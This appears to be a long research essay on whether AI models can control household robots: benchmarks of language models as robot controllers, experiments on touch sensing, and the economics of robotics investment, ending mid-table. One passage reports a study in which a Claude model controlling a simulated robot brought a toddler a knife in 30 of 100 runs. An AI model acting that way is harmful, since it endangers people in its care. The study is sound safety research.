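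Most of Astra's best tasks depend on deciding correctly, and most of its worst depend on precise movement. In the mahjong task, Zhang and colleagues observed Astra choosing the right tile, but it never completed the task. Pushing the T-shaped block is an exception, because it was among Astra's best tasks but takes little reasoning. Astra may have done well at it because a robot can push a block a little, check the result and push again.

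Tests on real robot arms found the same weakness. 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) reports that Astra put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20.

AI models are quickly getting better at controlling robots. XDOF, a robotics infrastructure company, tests models on 16 tasks with real two-armed robots and repeats each task 30 times. According to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), GPT-6 Astra succeeded 19.6% of the time, and GPT-6.2 Astra reached 41.2% two months later. The newer model also tied a knot and spread out a T-shirt. No model had managed the T-shirt task in 143 earlier trials.

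### What made the newer models better

*The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, a company that ranks robot policies, has the broadest evidence on whether general ability carries over. It compared 21 language models on coding and robot control and found a rank correlation of 0.81, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Models that write better code usually control robots better, contrary to what Brooks's remark would suggest.

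Coding skill may not cause all of the improvement, because newer models tend to be better at many things at once, including vision. The best robot controllers are also much better than their coding scores predict. GPT-6.2 Astra is 382 rating points above the trend set by earlier models, and Claude Fable 5.2 is 190 points above it. On Playground's scale, 400 points multiply the odds of beating a rival by ten, so these gaps multiply the odds by about nine and three, respectively. The gaps hardly change after adjusting for a broad measure of general intelligence.

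Larger gains in coding do not always come with larger gains in robot control. Between two versions of Google's Gemini 4, average coding performance rose from the 64th to the 84th percentile, but the robot rating rose by only 70 points. From GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, coding rose from the 79th to the 86th percentile, and the robot rating rose by 317 points.

Playground believes that companies have started to train their models specifically for robots, but its public data can't confirm this. Vedder's account of GPT-6 Astra supports it. If OpenAI did train the model on first-person video and teleoperation recordings, its success would show that one network can learn both language and physical control from data on both, not that language ability carries over to physical control.

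A general AI model now controls robot arms better on average than policies built for the purpose. Physical skill therefore doesn't seem to need a separate kind of network, which counts against the strongest version of the claim that it is different in kind. But models with similar coding scores differ widely in how well they control robots, which fits the view that robots need different data.

Toropov (2026), in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, gives a small example of how much depends on vision. Astra succeeded only 25% of the time on a simple test when it chose ready-made movements from text descriptions. When it worked from camera images and controlled the movements itself, it succeeded 90% of the time on a harder test. Conventional control software managed 30% on that harder test. The trials covered only one robot, and Toropov's company, Toloka, sells AI data and testing.

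### Thinking while the robot waits

Language models are still far too slow to control most movements on their own. Berman and colleagues estimate that balancing a legged robot takes about 83 commands a second, while the models in their tests produced one every 2.5 to 5 seconds. The researchers paused the simulation while a model generated each command, so their results show the best the models could do if speed didn't matter.

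Galbot did the same when it tested whether Astra could make a humanoid walk. One 30-second run took 250 requests to the model at about 40 seconds each, or nearly three hours. Even so, none of the five attempts reached the end of the obstacle course.

Slowness matters less for a robot arm bolted to a table, which can wait safely, but it is still expensive. Playground reports that the best language model finishes one in ten of the hardest tasks in a real-robot version of RoboDojo, and that each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs about $115 in computing.

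### Combining a language model with a trained policy

A slow model can make the decisions while a faster policy controls most of the robot's movements, as in Figure's first Helix. Galbot tested this with π0.5, which proposed a series of movements that Astra could accept or replace with its own.

| Simulated tasks | Astra alone | π0.5 alone | Together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten varied two-armed tasks | 26% | 16% | 48% |
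| Ten mostly simple one-armed tasks | 98% | 36% | 92% |
| Ten tasks with jointed hands (average score, with partial credit) | 17 | 44 | 62 |

Adding Astra tripled π0.5's success rate on the two-armed tasks, although π0.5 still supplied 86% of the movement. With jointed hands, Astra performed poorly on its own but again improved the trained policy. On simple picking and placing, Astra did slightly better without π0.5, which had no training on those tasks. Each success rate comes from only 50 trials, and the 16% figure comes from published results rather than Galbot's own runs.

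Combining a language model with a trained policy doesn't always help. In the July tests, every language model made the policy worse at tasks it already knew, because the model overrode good movements. On three new tasks that the policy could never do alone, only Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in a significant share of trials.

In *Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency*, Galanti, Shah and Dao (2026) went further and left all movement to software other than the language model. The model picks a short step, such as "put the red cup on the plate", and chooses a ready-made skill to carry it out. It then checks the camera image and the gripper's sensor, and tries again if the grasp failed. When told to put a doll in a basket, the robot couldn't see the doll and looked for it under a box.

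Adding a language model to the control policy raised success on a set of altered simulation tasks from 12.8% to 53.3% without any further training. On a real arm, it raised success from nearly zero to over 90% on tasks that mainly needed reasoning, but made no difference to simple picking and placing. Part of the gain in simulation may have come from conventional grasping software, which the language model could use but the policy alone could not. Still, the real-arm results are what one would expect if language models mostly improve decisions.

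It isn't always clear whether a model has failed at deciding what to do or at doing it. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes a simulated test in which a model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly. After one sentence telling it to hold the pot by the handles, the model lifted it steadily with both hands, so the awkward grip was partly due to missing knowledge. But all four general models in the test were worse than a specialised policy at jobs such as opening doors and pouring.

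### Good judgement can also fail to carry over

A model that makes sensible decisions in a conversation may make bad ones when it controls a robot. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models on six everyday situations, first as written scenarios and then with the model controlling a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in the written scenarios, but Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations.

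The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so the rates don't predict what would happen in ordinary homes. They attribute much of the difference to the models failing to understand their surroundings. Better reasoning is of limited use when a model has misread the room. For example, a model can correctly answer that toddlers shouldn't have knives and still hand one over if it doesn't recognise what the robot is holding.

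### Robot policies that start from words and pictures

Most vision-language-action models start from a network trained on text and images. Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, calls one of them, RT-2, the "GPT-3 moment" of robotics. RT-2 came in versions with 5 to 55 billion parameters, and the largest was the most capable, according to Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*. This suggests that a better starting model helps, but the gain may also come from a larger network learning more from the same robot recordings.

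Knowledge learned from words and pictures is not enough to control a robot. In Physical Intelligence's Robot Olympics test, the ordinary vision-language model never completed a task. It started with knowledge of what keys and pans are for, but none about how to move them.

Robot training can even damage the knowledge that a policy inherits. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *APT* that a demonstration may contain hundreds of images and movements but only one instruction, such as "pick up the bowl". If the robot picked up the bowl every time that scene appeared in training, the network can learn to reach for the bowl and ignore the words. Galanti and colleagues saw the same thing on a real arm, where their policy made almost the same movement whether they asked for the vegetarian item or the dangerous one.

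Xu and colleagues tested policies in familiar scenes after swapping the positions of objects or naming a different object. OpenVLA and π0, two well-known policies built on vision-language models, failed completely. π0.5, whose training protects the vision-language part from being overwritten, averaged 11% success.

Their own method first trains the part of the network that produces movements on images and actions without words, then adds the instructions. On a separate picking test, this first stage raised success with unfamiliar objects from 56% to 84%, using the same basic design. Learning to move first made the policy better at following instructions, apparently because it no longer had to learn both from such unbalanced data. The inherited language ability helped only once the robot had the physical skill to act on it.

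Researchers can also measure what other kinds of training contribute by removing them. *PLaW-VLA* (2026) describes a policy that trains first on video without robot actions and then on robot recordings, and that succeeded in 72.7% of trials on a simulated benchmark. Removing the video stage lowered the success rate by 3.7 percentage points, about half the 6.7-point drop from removing the robot stage. Removing both lowered it by 11.9 points. The experiment doesn't measure the contribution of text.

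Figure's Helix 2.5 is the best evidence that a robot can do without a model trained on web text and images. Its weights started out random, and it learned from recordings of human behaviour. But each of its policies did one fixed chore, and a robot that only folds towels has little need to understand language. Knowledge from text would presumably matter much more for a robot that has to respond to "make something without nuts". Figure's results also don't establish whether Helix 2.5 would have done better if it had started from a vision-language model and then learned from the same recordings.

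### AI as a robotics researcher

Even if language models never control a robot's fingers, they could speed up robotics by writing the software. The clearest measurement comes from Project Fetch, an experiment Anthropic published in November 2025. Two teams of four employees, none of them robotics experts, had to program a robot dog to fetch a beach ball. The team that could use Claude completed seven of eight tasks, and the team without it completed six. On the tasks both completed, the Claude team took about half as long. However, the experiment covered a single day with two small teams, and much of the work was connecting to the dog's sensors and software.

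Berman and colleagues tested whether models could do more of the research alone. They gave each model four hours and a graphics chip to train a walking policy by reinforcement learning. The model designed the training environment, the network and the reward, which scores the robot's behaviour. GPT-5.4 and Claude Mythos Preview produced the most competent policies, and newer Claude models generally did better than older ones. No model got the humanoid to stand up this way, but several wrote ordinary control programs that balanced a simulated robot dog for nearly two seconds.

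Engineers had a mixed experience with coding agents in a harder setting. Comsysto Reply's *Post-Qualification Contribution* describes a team that worked on a robotics contest for six weeks alongside their day jobs, relied heavily on coding agents, and didn't reach the top 30. There was no comparison with a similar team working without agents, so the result doesn't show whether the agents saved time.

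Faster programming also doesn't remove the need for physical trials. Confirming a failure rate below 0.1% requires 3,000 trials without a failure. XDOF's six robot stations can run 480 trials a day, so this would take them more than six days, even if an AI system had written the new controller in ten minutes. More robots would shorten the wait, but adding them takes money.

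## Does dexterity require a sense of touch?

GPT-6 Astra often chose the right object and then failed to insert it or pour from it. Most robot policies rely on cameras, which don't measure how hard a plug is pressing against its socket. Brooks thinks robots won't become dexterous without this kind of information, because people's skill with objects depends heavily on touch.

### What a hand can feel

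A human hand has about 17,000 sensitive touch receptors in its hairless skin, with about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Brooks describes four main kinds of nerve ending:

- Merkel cell complexes respond to gentle indentation, which helps people distinguish shapes and textures.
- Meissner corpuscles respond to the tiny vibrations of an object that is starting to slip.
- Pacinian corpuscles, deeper in the skin, respond to vibrations from further away.
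- Ruffini endings respond to stretching of the skin.

Meissner corpuscles in the skin respond to slips too small to see, while a camera can record larger ones, such as a wet glass sliding through someone's fingers. Other sensors in the body measure the muscles' length and their tension, which depends on how hard a person is pushing or pulling.

Brooks's evidence includes two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In one, a volunteer takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the other, with her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbles in the box, fails to pick up a match from the table, and takes about four times as long to light a match.

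Touch made the volunteer much faster, but she still lit the match without it. She could see her hands and feel the forces in her muscles. She had also learned to handle matches with normal fingertips, so the experiment doesn't show whether somebody could learn the skill without touch.

### Fifteen chores meant to defeat cameras and grippers

In September 2025, Benjie Holson proposed a Robot Olympics of 15 chores in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*. He wrote that robots trained on demonstrations had no force feedback at the wrist, no sense of touch, little finger control beyond opening and closing, and precision of only 1 to 3 centimetres. Robots can fold towels within those limits, so Holson chose chores that he thought would require more.

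To win a medal, a company had to be the first to submit an uncut video, at normal speed, of a robot doing the chore on its own. The robot could take up to ten times as long as Holson, so even the volunteer with numb fingertips would have been fast enough. Companies soon managed most of the chores:

| Event | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doors | Push open a door with a round knob (IHMC Robotics) | Push through a self-closing door (unclaimed) | Pull open a self-closing door and go through (Physical Intelligence) |
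| Laundry | Fold an inside-out T-shirt (Physical Intelligence) | Turn a sock inside out (Physical Intelligence) | Fix a dress shirt's inside-out sleeve, fasten a button and hang it up (unclaimed) |
| Tools | Clean a window with a spray and paper towels (Physical Intelligence) | Make a peanut butter sandwich (Physical Intelligence) | Turn a key in a lock (Physical Intelligence, with an easier start) |
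| Fingertips | Roll up matching socks (Sunday) | Use a dog-waste bag (Physical Intelligence) | Peel an orange (Physical Intelligence, with a forbidden tool) |
| Wet work | Wipe a counter with a wet sponge (Physical Intelligence) | Clean peanut butter off its own hand (Physical Intelligence) | Wash a greasy pan (Physical Intelligence) |

Physical Intelligence presented its entries on 22 December 2025, about three and a half months after Holson's challenge. Scientific American credits the company with 11 chores, but this seems to include the orange, which Physical Intelligence didn't count as a success. The robot picked up its key from a table, but Holson had wanted someone to drop a keyring into its hand. The company used arms on a fixed base for some chores.

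The robots' average success rate was only 52%, so a successful video didn't mean that a robot could do the chore reliably. The robots were also slow, taking 66 seconds to use the key and 2 minutes 46 seconds to peel the orange, according to Machine Heart's *How a Chinese Company Swept the Embodied Intelligence Olympics*. But they did all this with two-fingered grippers and no force sensors.

In April 2026 the Chinese company Xingdong Era beat some of these results. GMT8 Press' *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* (2026) reports that the company's robot peeled an orange without a tool. Machine Heart gives the time as 1 minute 47 seconds and attributes the company's success to pretraining, better visual attention and frequent replanning rather than to touch.

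Holson had expected that robots would need force feedback to spread peanut butter and wipe glass, and hands with many fingers to handle keys and socks. *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain*, a newsletter post, quotes him as saying he was "wrong on all those counts". He told Scientific American that more demonstrations had apparently been enough.

### What the contest left open

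These results show that a robot can use a key or spread peanut butter without touch sensors. Physical Intelligence trained its robots on these chores by teleoperation, so the results don't refute Brooks's claim about video.

Teleoperation can record some information about force even if the robot has no force sensor. For example, an operator might move the controls as if to push a sponge one centimetre into a counter. The arm can't reach that position, so its motors press the sponge against the counter. A policy that copies the operator's command will press down too, but a video of a person wiping a counter doesn't contain a command to copy.

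*Beyond Implicit Force* (2026) measured how much information about force matters when a robot wipes a board. One policy hovered over the board instead of pressing on it, and succeeded in 15% of trials. The standard policy, which captured force implicitly, succeeded in 60%. Adding an estimate of force based on how hard the robot's motors were working raised success to 90–95%. A robot can therefore get useful information about force without sensors in its fingertips.

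Human demonstrations wouldn't replace robot data even if they recorded touch. *Unified Visual-Tactile-Action Modeling from Human Demonstrations for Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) describes a policy trained on human demonstrations with recorded touch, plus 150 robot demonstrations for each of five tasks. It averaged 70% across the tasks, but a version trained only on the human demonstrations scored zero on every one.

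The contest also tested each chore separately, whereas Brooks's claim is about general dexterity. He told Scientific American that a robot's performance at one thing "fools us into thinking that it has the same general competence as a human". Holson similarly says that Physical Intelligence's robots might fail if the table, lighting or sock were different. He estimates that each step towards generality takes about ten times as much data. Turning a sock inside out took about eight hours of data, so by his estimate the next step would take about 80 hours and the one after that about 800.

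### The same policy with and without touch

Controlled experiments are better evidence on whether touch helps, because researchers can keep everything else the same. Yang, Tangri and colleagues (2026) did this at the Toyota Research Institute for *Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras*. They put a pressure-sensitive pad on the inside of each finger of a two-fingered gripper. Each pad measured pressure on a 32-by-16 grid, giving the two pads 1,024 points in total, about as many as there are receptors in one human fingertip.

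The researchers trained policies with and without the pressure maps, using about 200 successful demonstrations of each task. For three tasks, they also removed the wrist camera's images, leaving two other views. They ran 1,000 trials in all.

| Task | Wrist camera | Success without touch | Success with touch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Place a rigid block | Yes | 60% | 60% |
| Place a block in a tight space | Yes | 50% | 63% |
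| Place a sponge without squashing it | Yes | 76% | 88% |
| Put a straw through a cup lid | Yes | 43% | 65% |
| Take a marker out of an opaque bag | No | 22% | 82% |
| Take a marker out of an opaque bag | Yes | 50% | 72% |
| Insert a plug | No | 15% | 47% |
| Insert a plug | Yes | 33% | 50% |
| Wipe a whiteboard | No | 22% | 72% |
| Wipe a whiteboard | Yes | 47% | 65% |

Touch made little difference to placing objects in plain view, and the gains there could be due to chance. When the robot had no wrist camera, touch helped greatly with the bag, the plug and the whiteboard, raising success across the three tasks from 35 of 180 trials to 120. With a wrist camera, touch raised success from 78 of 180 to 112. So the wrist camera provided some of the same information as touch, but not all of it.

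The robot also did better with touch and no wrist camera than with a wrist camera and no touch on all three tasks, though the difference for the plug could be due to chance. The experiment used one robot, one kind of touch sensor and one training run for each policy. The gains from touch might be smaller for a model with much more pretraining, such as π0.6.

Other experiments also found the largest benefits in tasks that depend on contact. In *A2I-VLA* (2026), a new model that uses force and touch inserted an Ethernet plug in 85% of trials, compared with 45% for the camera-based π0.5. It put a ring on a shaft in 100% of trials, compared with 85% for π0.5. These were different models, so touch may not explain the whole gap. ForceVLA, which also uses force, succeeded in 50% of trials with the plug and 90% with the ring, only one more success in 20 trials than π0.5 on each task.

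Having touch data is not enough. *ContactBench 1.0* (Xiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested camera-only policies and versions with touch on six everyday tasks. The camera-only policies struggled to respond to contact, but adding touch didn't meaningfully improve them. The researchers suspect that the sensors covered too little of the robot's hand and that the policies had trouble turning touch readings into suitable movements. Touch sensors also miss some direct information. For example, a pad on a finger measures its contact with a key, but only indirectly measures the key's contact with the lock.

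Training a policy to predict touch may help it use touch readings. *Unified Visual-Tactile-Action Modeling from Human Demonstrations for Dexterous Manipulation* reports that its policy's average score fell from 70% to 42% without the part of the network that predicted touch, even though the policy still received touch readings. Removing those readings as well lowered the score to 26%. With only ten trials per task, the exact sizes of these drops are uncertain, but learning to predict touch seems to have mattered at least as much as having the sensors.

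### When a camera can stand in for touch

Holson attributes Physical Intelligence's success to the fact that a camera near the fingers can show "how everything smushes". The robot's rubber fingertips bend when they press on something. A knife bends as it spreads peanut butter, and the bread flattens underneath. With enough examples, a network can learn from these changes how hard to press.

The physics is simple for a springy material. The force F is roughly

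F = kx

where k is the stiffness and x is how far the material bends. Suppose a camera can detect a movement of 0.2 millimetres. If the fingertip bends by one millimetre for each newton of force, the camera can detect about 0.2 newtons, roughly the weight of 20 grams. If the fingertip and the object are 100 times stiffer, the camera can't detect anything below 20 newtons, about the weight of two kilograms. Soft fingers therefore make it much easier to estimate force from images.

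In Yang and colleagues' whiteboard test, a wrist camera was about as good as touch for controlling the wiping. Once the robot had picked up the eraser, it finished the job in 28 of 31 trials with a wrist camera and no touch, 39 of 42 with both, and only 13 of 23 with neither. Most of the benefit that touch still added came from picking up the eraser.

Researchers can also train a network to estimate touch from images. *Imagining the Sense of Touch* (2026) found that a policy using such estimates often recovered much of the benefit of real touch sensors. But the estimates may work only from familiar viewpoints. *Distilling Touch into Vision-Only Policies for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) used touch during training and only cameras afterwards. When the camera view changed in simulation, average success on four tasks fell by 19 percentage points, and success at inserting a tube fell from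 92% to 58%.

Cameras are much less useful when something blocks their view. Harvey (2025), in *The Robot Olympics Are Here*, notes that when Physical Intelligence's robot put a dog-waste bag over its hand, the bag covered the wrist cameras. The robot still completed the chore, so a policy can work briefly without a useful close-up view, at least if the bag behaves as it did in training.

Objects that look the same but feel different are a harder problem. *TacO* (2026), a comparison of touch sensors, included light and heavy objects that robots couldn't tell apart by sight. Camera-only policies tended to choose an average grip for both, and typically failed to lift the heavy object fully. Policies with touch learned a different grip for each weight. With one of the touch sensors, however, the robot did worse than with cameras alone.

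Homes have many such differences. Xiang and colleagues mention a doorknob that may need to turn 45 or 60 degrees, and a socket that may be loose or tight. A robot could still discover these differences by trying. If a heavy object doesn't rise, the next images will show this, and a policy with memory could grip harder. Trial and error is fine for a can of beans but risky with a wine glass.

More data may not remove the advantage of touch. *ViTacWorld* (2026) compared versions of π0.5 with and without touch as artificially generated training examples were added. After two rounds, average success on four tasks had risen by 34.5 percentage points without touch and 36.5 with it, so the gap between the two versions didn't shrink.

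Touch may also reduce the number of demonstrations a robot needs. *Multi-Resolution Tactile Imitation Learning for Contact-Rich Robotic Manipulation* (2026) reports that policies using touch had high success on five tasks with 30 demonstrations each, while camera-only policies failed. Physical Intelligence used 176 demonstrations to teach its camera-only robot to turn a sock inside out, according to Machine Heart. The tasks differed, so this comparison is only weak evidence, but it fits Holson's impression that enough demonstrations can make up for missing sensors.

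### Robots with touch-sensitive hands

Some household robots now have both cameras and touch sensors in their hands. Figure says the fingertips of its Figure 03 robot can detect a force equal to the weight of three grams, enough to feel a paperclip. The robot also has cameras in its palms. In January 2026, Figure showed it unscrewing a bottle cap, taking one pill from a medicine box, pushing 5 millilitres from a syringe and picking metal parts out of a pile.

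These tasks are good tests of touch, because fingers block the view of a pill and a syringe's resistance is hard to judge from an image. But Figure published no success rates for them and no comparison with the touch sensors switched off. The palm cameras may explain much of the robot's performance.

Cost is one reason most policies still use only cameras. Sacra's *Mike Xia, CEO of Anvil Robotics, on humanoid vs. non-humanoid robots* prices a complete camera at about $12, while a sensor that measures force and torque costs thousands of dollars. Xia attributes the popularity of camera-based models largely to convenience. Cheaper touch pads exist, but Yang and colleagues found that replacing a pad changed the readings. A household robot would need replacement fingertips that work without retraining.

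Touch sensors also create a data problem, because most video of people has no touch readings. But in *SimpleTouch* (2026), a policy with no large-scale pretraining on robot tasks with touch averaged 71.3% on four real tasks, compared with 62.5% for a model that had such pretraining. A company might therefore be able to pretrain on ordinary video and add touch later with a modest amount of robot data.

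### Chores that would test Brooks's claim

After robots completed most of the first set, Holson, in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, published 15 harder challenges:

- Eggs: catch a thrown egg, fry one and slide it onto a plate, or separate the yolk using the shell.
- Tools: clean up a large ketchup spill, hammer in a nail, or throw a yo-yo.
- Bedroom: make a bed, put on a fitted sheet, or put a duvet in its cover.
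- Fingertips: open a granola bar, turn to page 67 of a paperback, or sort a poker hand while holding it.
- Full body: carry a coffee table through a door with a person, take out the rubbish, or get into a car and fasten the seat belt.

As of early December 2026, no robot appears to have won any of these medals. Figure's Helix 2.5 made beds by arranging only a duvet and two pillows, while Holson's version of the task also includes a top sheet and a bottom sheet.

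Humanoids at a competition in Beijing in August 2026 broke sporting records but struggled to hammer nails, according to Nature's *‘Robot Olympics’ reveal humanoids’ rapid progress — and flaws* (2026). A robot hand controlled remotely by a person won the competition's nail-fixing event, according to *Gold Medals at the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games* by MANUS, the company that made the operator's gloves. This suggests that robot hands are physically capable of hammering nails and that controlling them autonomously is the harder part.

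Many of Holson's new challenges wouldn't reveal much about whether dexterity requires touch. Catching an egg mainly requires speed, and a robot can use a camera to check whether any ketchup is left on the counter. Peeling an orange is also less informative now that Xingdong Era's robot has done it by hand, apparently without relying on touch.

The duvet cover is a much better test of whether a robot needs touch, because the robot has to hold the corners of the duvet inside a cloth bag that hides them. Holson allows 46 minutes for this, ten times what he took himself. Sorting cards in the hand is also a good test, because the fingers cover the cards and the cards can slide against each other. The best remaining tests from the first set are buttoning the dress shirt and turning a key into position with the hand that caught it.

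The best test of whether dexterity requires touch would probably be finding a key at the bottom of a full bag. The bag hides the key, so the robot has to distinguish it from coins and pens by feel. Researchers could train the same model with and without touch, give both versions a wrist camera, and test them on unfamiliar bags and keys. If the camera-only version caught up after ten times as many demonstrations, companies could keep relying mainly on cameras. Otherwise, they would have to start recording touch on a large scale.

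## Does large corporate investment speed progress?

Recording touch on a large scale would be expensive, but robot companies have more money to spend than ever. Investment probably brings useful household robots closer, though by much less than one might expect from the amounts involved, because some of the work has to be done in a fixed order and each further gain from data may cost more than the last.

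### How much investors have put in

Estimates of total investment in robotics depend on which companies and regions are counted. *Robotics & Physical AI VC Trends* (Javaheri, 2026), a report for the data firm PitchBook, covers venture capital worldwide but apparently excludes driverless cars. *State of Robotics* (2026), from the investment firm F-Prime, includes driverless cars but covers only the Americas, Europe and Israel.

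| Billions of dollars | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robotics worldwide (Javaheri) | 13.3 | 9.9 | 10.3 | 13.7 | 27.7 |
| Robotics without Asia (F-Prime) | 18.9 | 13.0 | 8.5 | 19.9 | 20.4 |
| Of which driverless vehicles | 9.7 | 4.1 | About 2 | 8.4 | About 1 |
| Of which humanoids and general robot models | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 2.0 | 6.1 |

F-Prime's total hardly grew in 2025, but only because driverless vehicles attracted so little investment. Excluding them, the total rose from $11.5 billion to more than $19 billion. Other counts differ even more. Keay (2026), in *Robotics Funding Rounds by Month*, puts the 2025 total at about $35 billion.

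All the trackers show much higher funding in 2026. F-Prime had counted $50.7 billion in robotics funding by the end of September and projected $60.7 billion for the year, according to *Robotics Funding Is Set to Nearly Triple in 2026 to $60.7 Billion* (Faisal, 2026). Almost a third of the September total came from one $16 billion round for Waymo, the driverless-car company. Humanoid start-ups had raised nearly $12 billion by late November, more than twice their 2025 record, according to *Investors have put nearly $12 billion into humanoid robots this year* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

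These sums are still small beside spending on other AI. Venture investors put $510 billion into companies of all kinds in the first half of 2026, according to the headline of Riley (2026), *Global venture funding hits record $510B in first half*. AI companies received 80% of venture funding in the first quarter, according to *Market snapshot* (2026), and OpenAI alone raised $122 billion. That round was about ten times what all humanoid start-ups raised in eleven months.

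Little robotics investment goes towards housework. Military and security robots were the largest category in PitchBook's 2025 count, at $8 billion. But venture totals leave out what large companies spend on their own robots. For example, Amazon has built a robot model with 62 billion parameters and runs it on 500 robots, according to HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*.

### Physical Intelligence and Figure

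Investors valued Physical Intelligence at $2.4 billion in November 2024, $5.6 billion a year later and $11.5 billion in 2026. By October 2026 it was in talks to raise at least $1 billion more at a valuation of about $20 billion, although it had no revenue, according to *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* (Dina, 2026).

A valuation is the price investors put on the whole company, so it is a poor guide to how much research the company can afford. Physical Intelligence had raised roughly $2 billion by then, about a tenth of the proposed valuation. Skild AI, a rival that also makes robot models, does have income. It said in September that its sales were running at more than $100 million a year, and it had reached a $14 billion valuation in January.

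Figure's valuation is harder to connect to its products. It reached $39 billion in September 2025, when the company had shipped about 150 robots, according to Activant Capital's *Robots* (2026), or $260 million per robot. FANUC, which has installed more than a million industrial robots and sells about $5.5 billion of equipment and services a year, was worth about $36 billion. Activant, itself an investor, calls Figure "pre-revenue", but Figure says it has had robots working for a paying customer since December 2024 (The Robot Report, 2026).

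Figure's $3.5 billion compute commitment is also spread over several years. Reuters' *AI cloud firm Nscale commits compute worth $3.5 billion* (2026) describes a deal in which the cloud company Nscale sets aside computing power for Figure. Koetsier's *Figure Commits $3.5 Billion To Nvidia-Backed Nscale* (2026) points out that Figure had raised only $1.9 billion in its history. Figure will therefore need new investors or a lot of customers to pay the bill.

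One likely investor is the chipmaker NVIDIA, which was in talks in October to put another $1 billion into Figure, according to The News International's *Nvidia eyes major investment in Figure AI robotics* (2026). If Nscale, which NVIDIA also backs, fills Figure's order with NVIDIA chips, NVIDIA will get some of its investment in Figure back as sales, so its willingness to invest is weaker evidence about the robots than an outsider's would be.

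### What money can buy

Data is the most obvious thing for a company to buy. *Figure's Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that Figure plans to spend $1 billion in a year paying people to film their chores. At September's rate of 35 minutes of video a second, Figure would receive about 18 million hours in that year, at about $54 an hour. The large improvement from pretraining Helix 2.5 on such recordings is the best evidence that a company can buy better household skills.

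With $3.5 billion, Figure could also buy far more computing power than is usual in robotics. If it paid $3 an hour for a chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, it would get about 1.7 × 10²⁷ operations. That is more than three times the computation used to train Grok 4 and almost 3,000 times that used to train NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5.

Large orders make parts cheaper. In many industries, the cost of a product falls by a roughly constant percentage each time total production doubles. If the figure for humanoids were 20%, raising total production from 10,000 robots to a million would cut the cost per robot by about 77%. Driverless cars benefited in this way from cheaper lidar, a laser sensor that measures distances. Waymo said in 2017 that it had reduced the cost of its main lidar by 90%, from about $75,000.

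More robots also let engineers run more experiments at once. The 3,000 ten-minute trials needed to confirm a failure rate below 0.1% take 500 hours on one robot but five hours on 100 robots, if there are enough people to reset the rooms. A company can also test ten hand designs at the same time instead of guessing which is best.

Finally, a rich owner can pay a team through years of losses. This may matter more in robotics than in software, because a half-finished household robot earns almost nothing, while an early chatbot could attract paying users.

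According to Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026), faster progress depends on good training data and on successfully combining large models, simulation and an understanding of the physical world. A company can commission the data and hire people to work on the combination, but it can't be sure when they will succeed.

### Work that has to happen in order

Suppose a household robot needs a ten-year development programme. Extra effort can shorten six of those years, for instance by collecting data faster, but four years consist of steps that have to follow one another. With k times the effort, the programme takes

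T = 4 + 6/k

years. With ten times the effort, T is 4.6 years, so the programme runs about twice as fast. A hundred times the effort gives 4.06 years, so the second tenfold increase saves only about six months. No amount of effort gets the time below four years. Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who used a similar argument in 1967 about adding processors to a computer.

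The result depends mostly on how much of the work is fixed:

| Fixed part of a ten-year programme | Time with ten times the effort | Speed-up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | 1.9 years | 5.3 times |
| 4 years | 4.6 years | 2.2 times |
| 8 years | 8.2 years | 1.2 times |

The result should be close to the top row if robots mainly lack data, and nearer the bottom if their bodies and safety limit the pace of progress. The formula doesn't apply if physical skill needs an idea that nobody has had yet, because nobody knows how long finding it will take.

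Durability tests are an example of fixed work. The household robot NEO has a rated life of 2,000,000 load cycles. At ten cycles a minute, day and night, a test of that length takes 139 days. Testing 100 robots together shows how much they vary, but it doesn't shorten the test. If a tendon snaps on day 130, the engineers have to redesign it and start again. They can run the cycles faster, but the extra heat may cause failures that would never happen in a kitchen.

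O’Shei (2026) makes a similar argument about factories in *Physical AI funding cannot bypass deployment economics*. Training in simulation doesn't remove mechanical wear, sensor drift or the difficulty of fitting a robot into an existing workplace, and the time staff spend repeatedly rescuing a robot can cancel out the labour it saves. The article is a short opinion piece without measurements, but these problems do tend to appear only after a robot has been in use for a while.

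Ten times the money also buys less than ten times the effort, because experienced roboticists are scarce. When every company is hiring, part of the money only raises their pay. If effort grew with the square root of spending, ten times the money would produce 3.2 times the effort, and the programme in the example would take 5.9 years.

### Why each gain can cost ten times more

Data has its own limit. Suppose that a robot's success rate S, in per cent, grows with the logarithm of its training data:

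S = 50 + 10 log₁₀(D / 1,000,000)

where D is the number of hours recorded. The logarithm rises by one whenever D grows tenfold, so each tenfold increase adds ten percentage points. At $100 an hour, the costs are:

| Success rate | Hours of data | Total cost | Cost of the last ten points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1 million | $100 million | |
| 60% | 10 million | $1 billion | $900 million |
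| 70% | 100 million | $10 billion | $9 billion |
| 80% | 1 billion | $100 billion | $90 billion |

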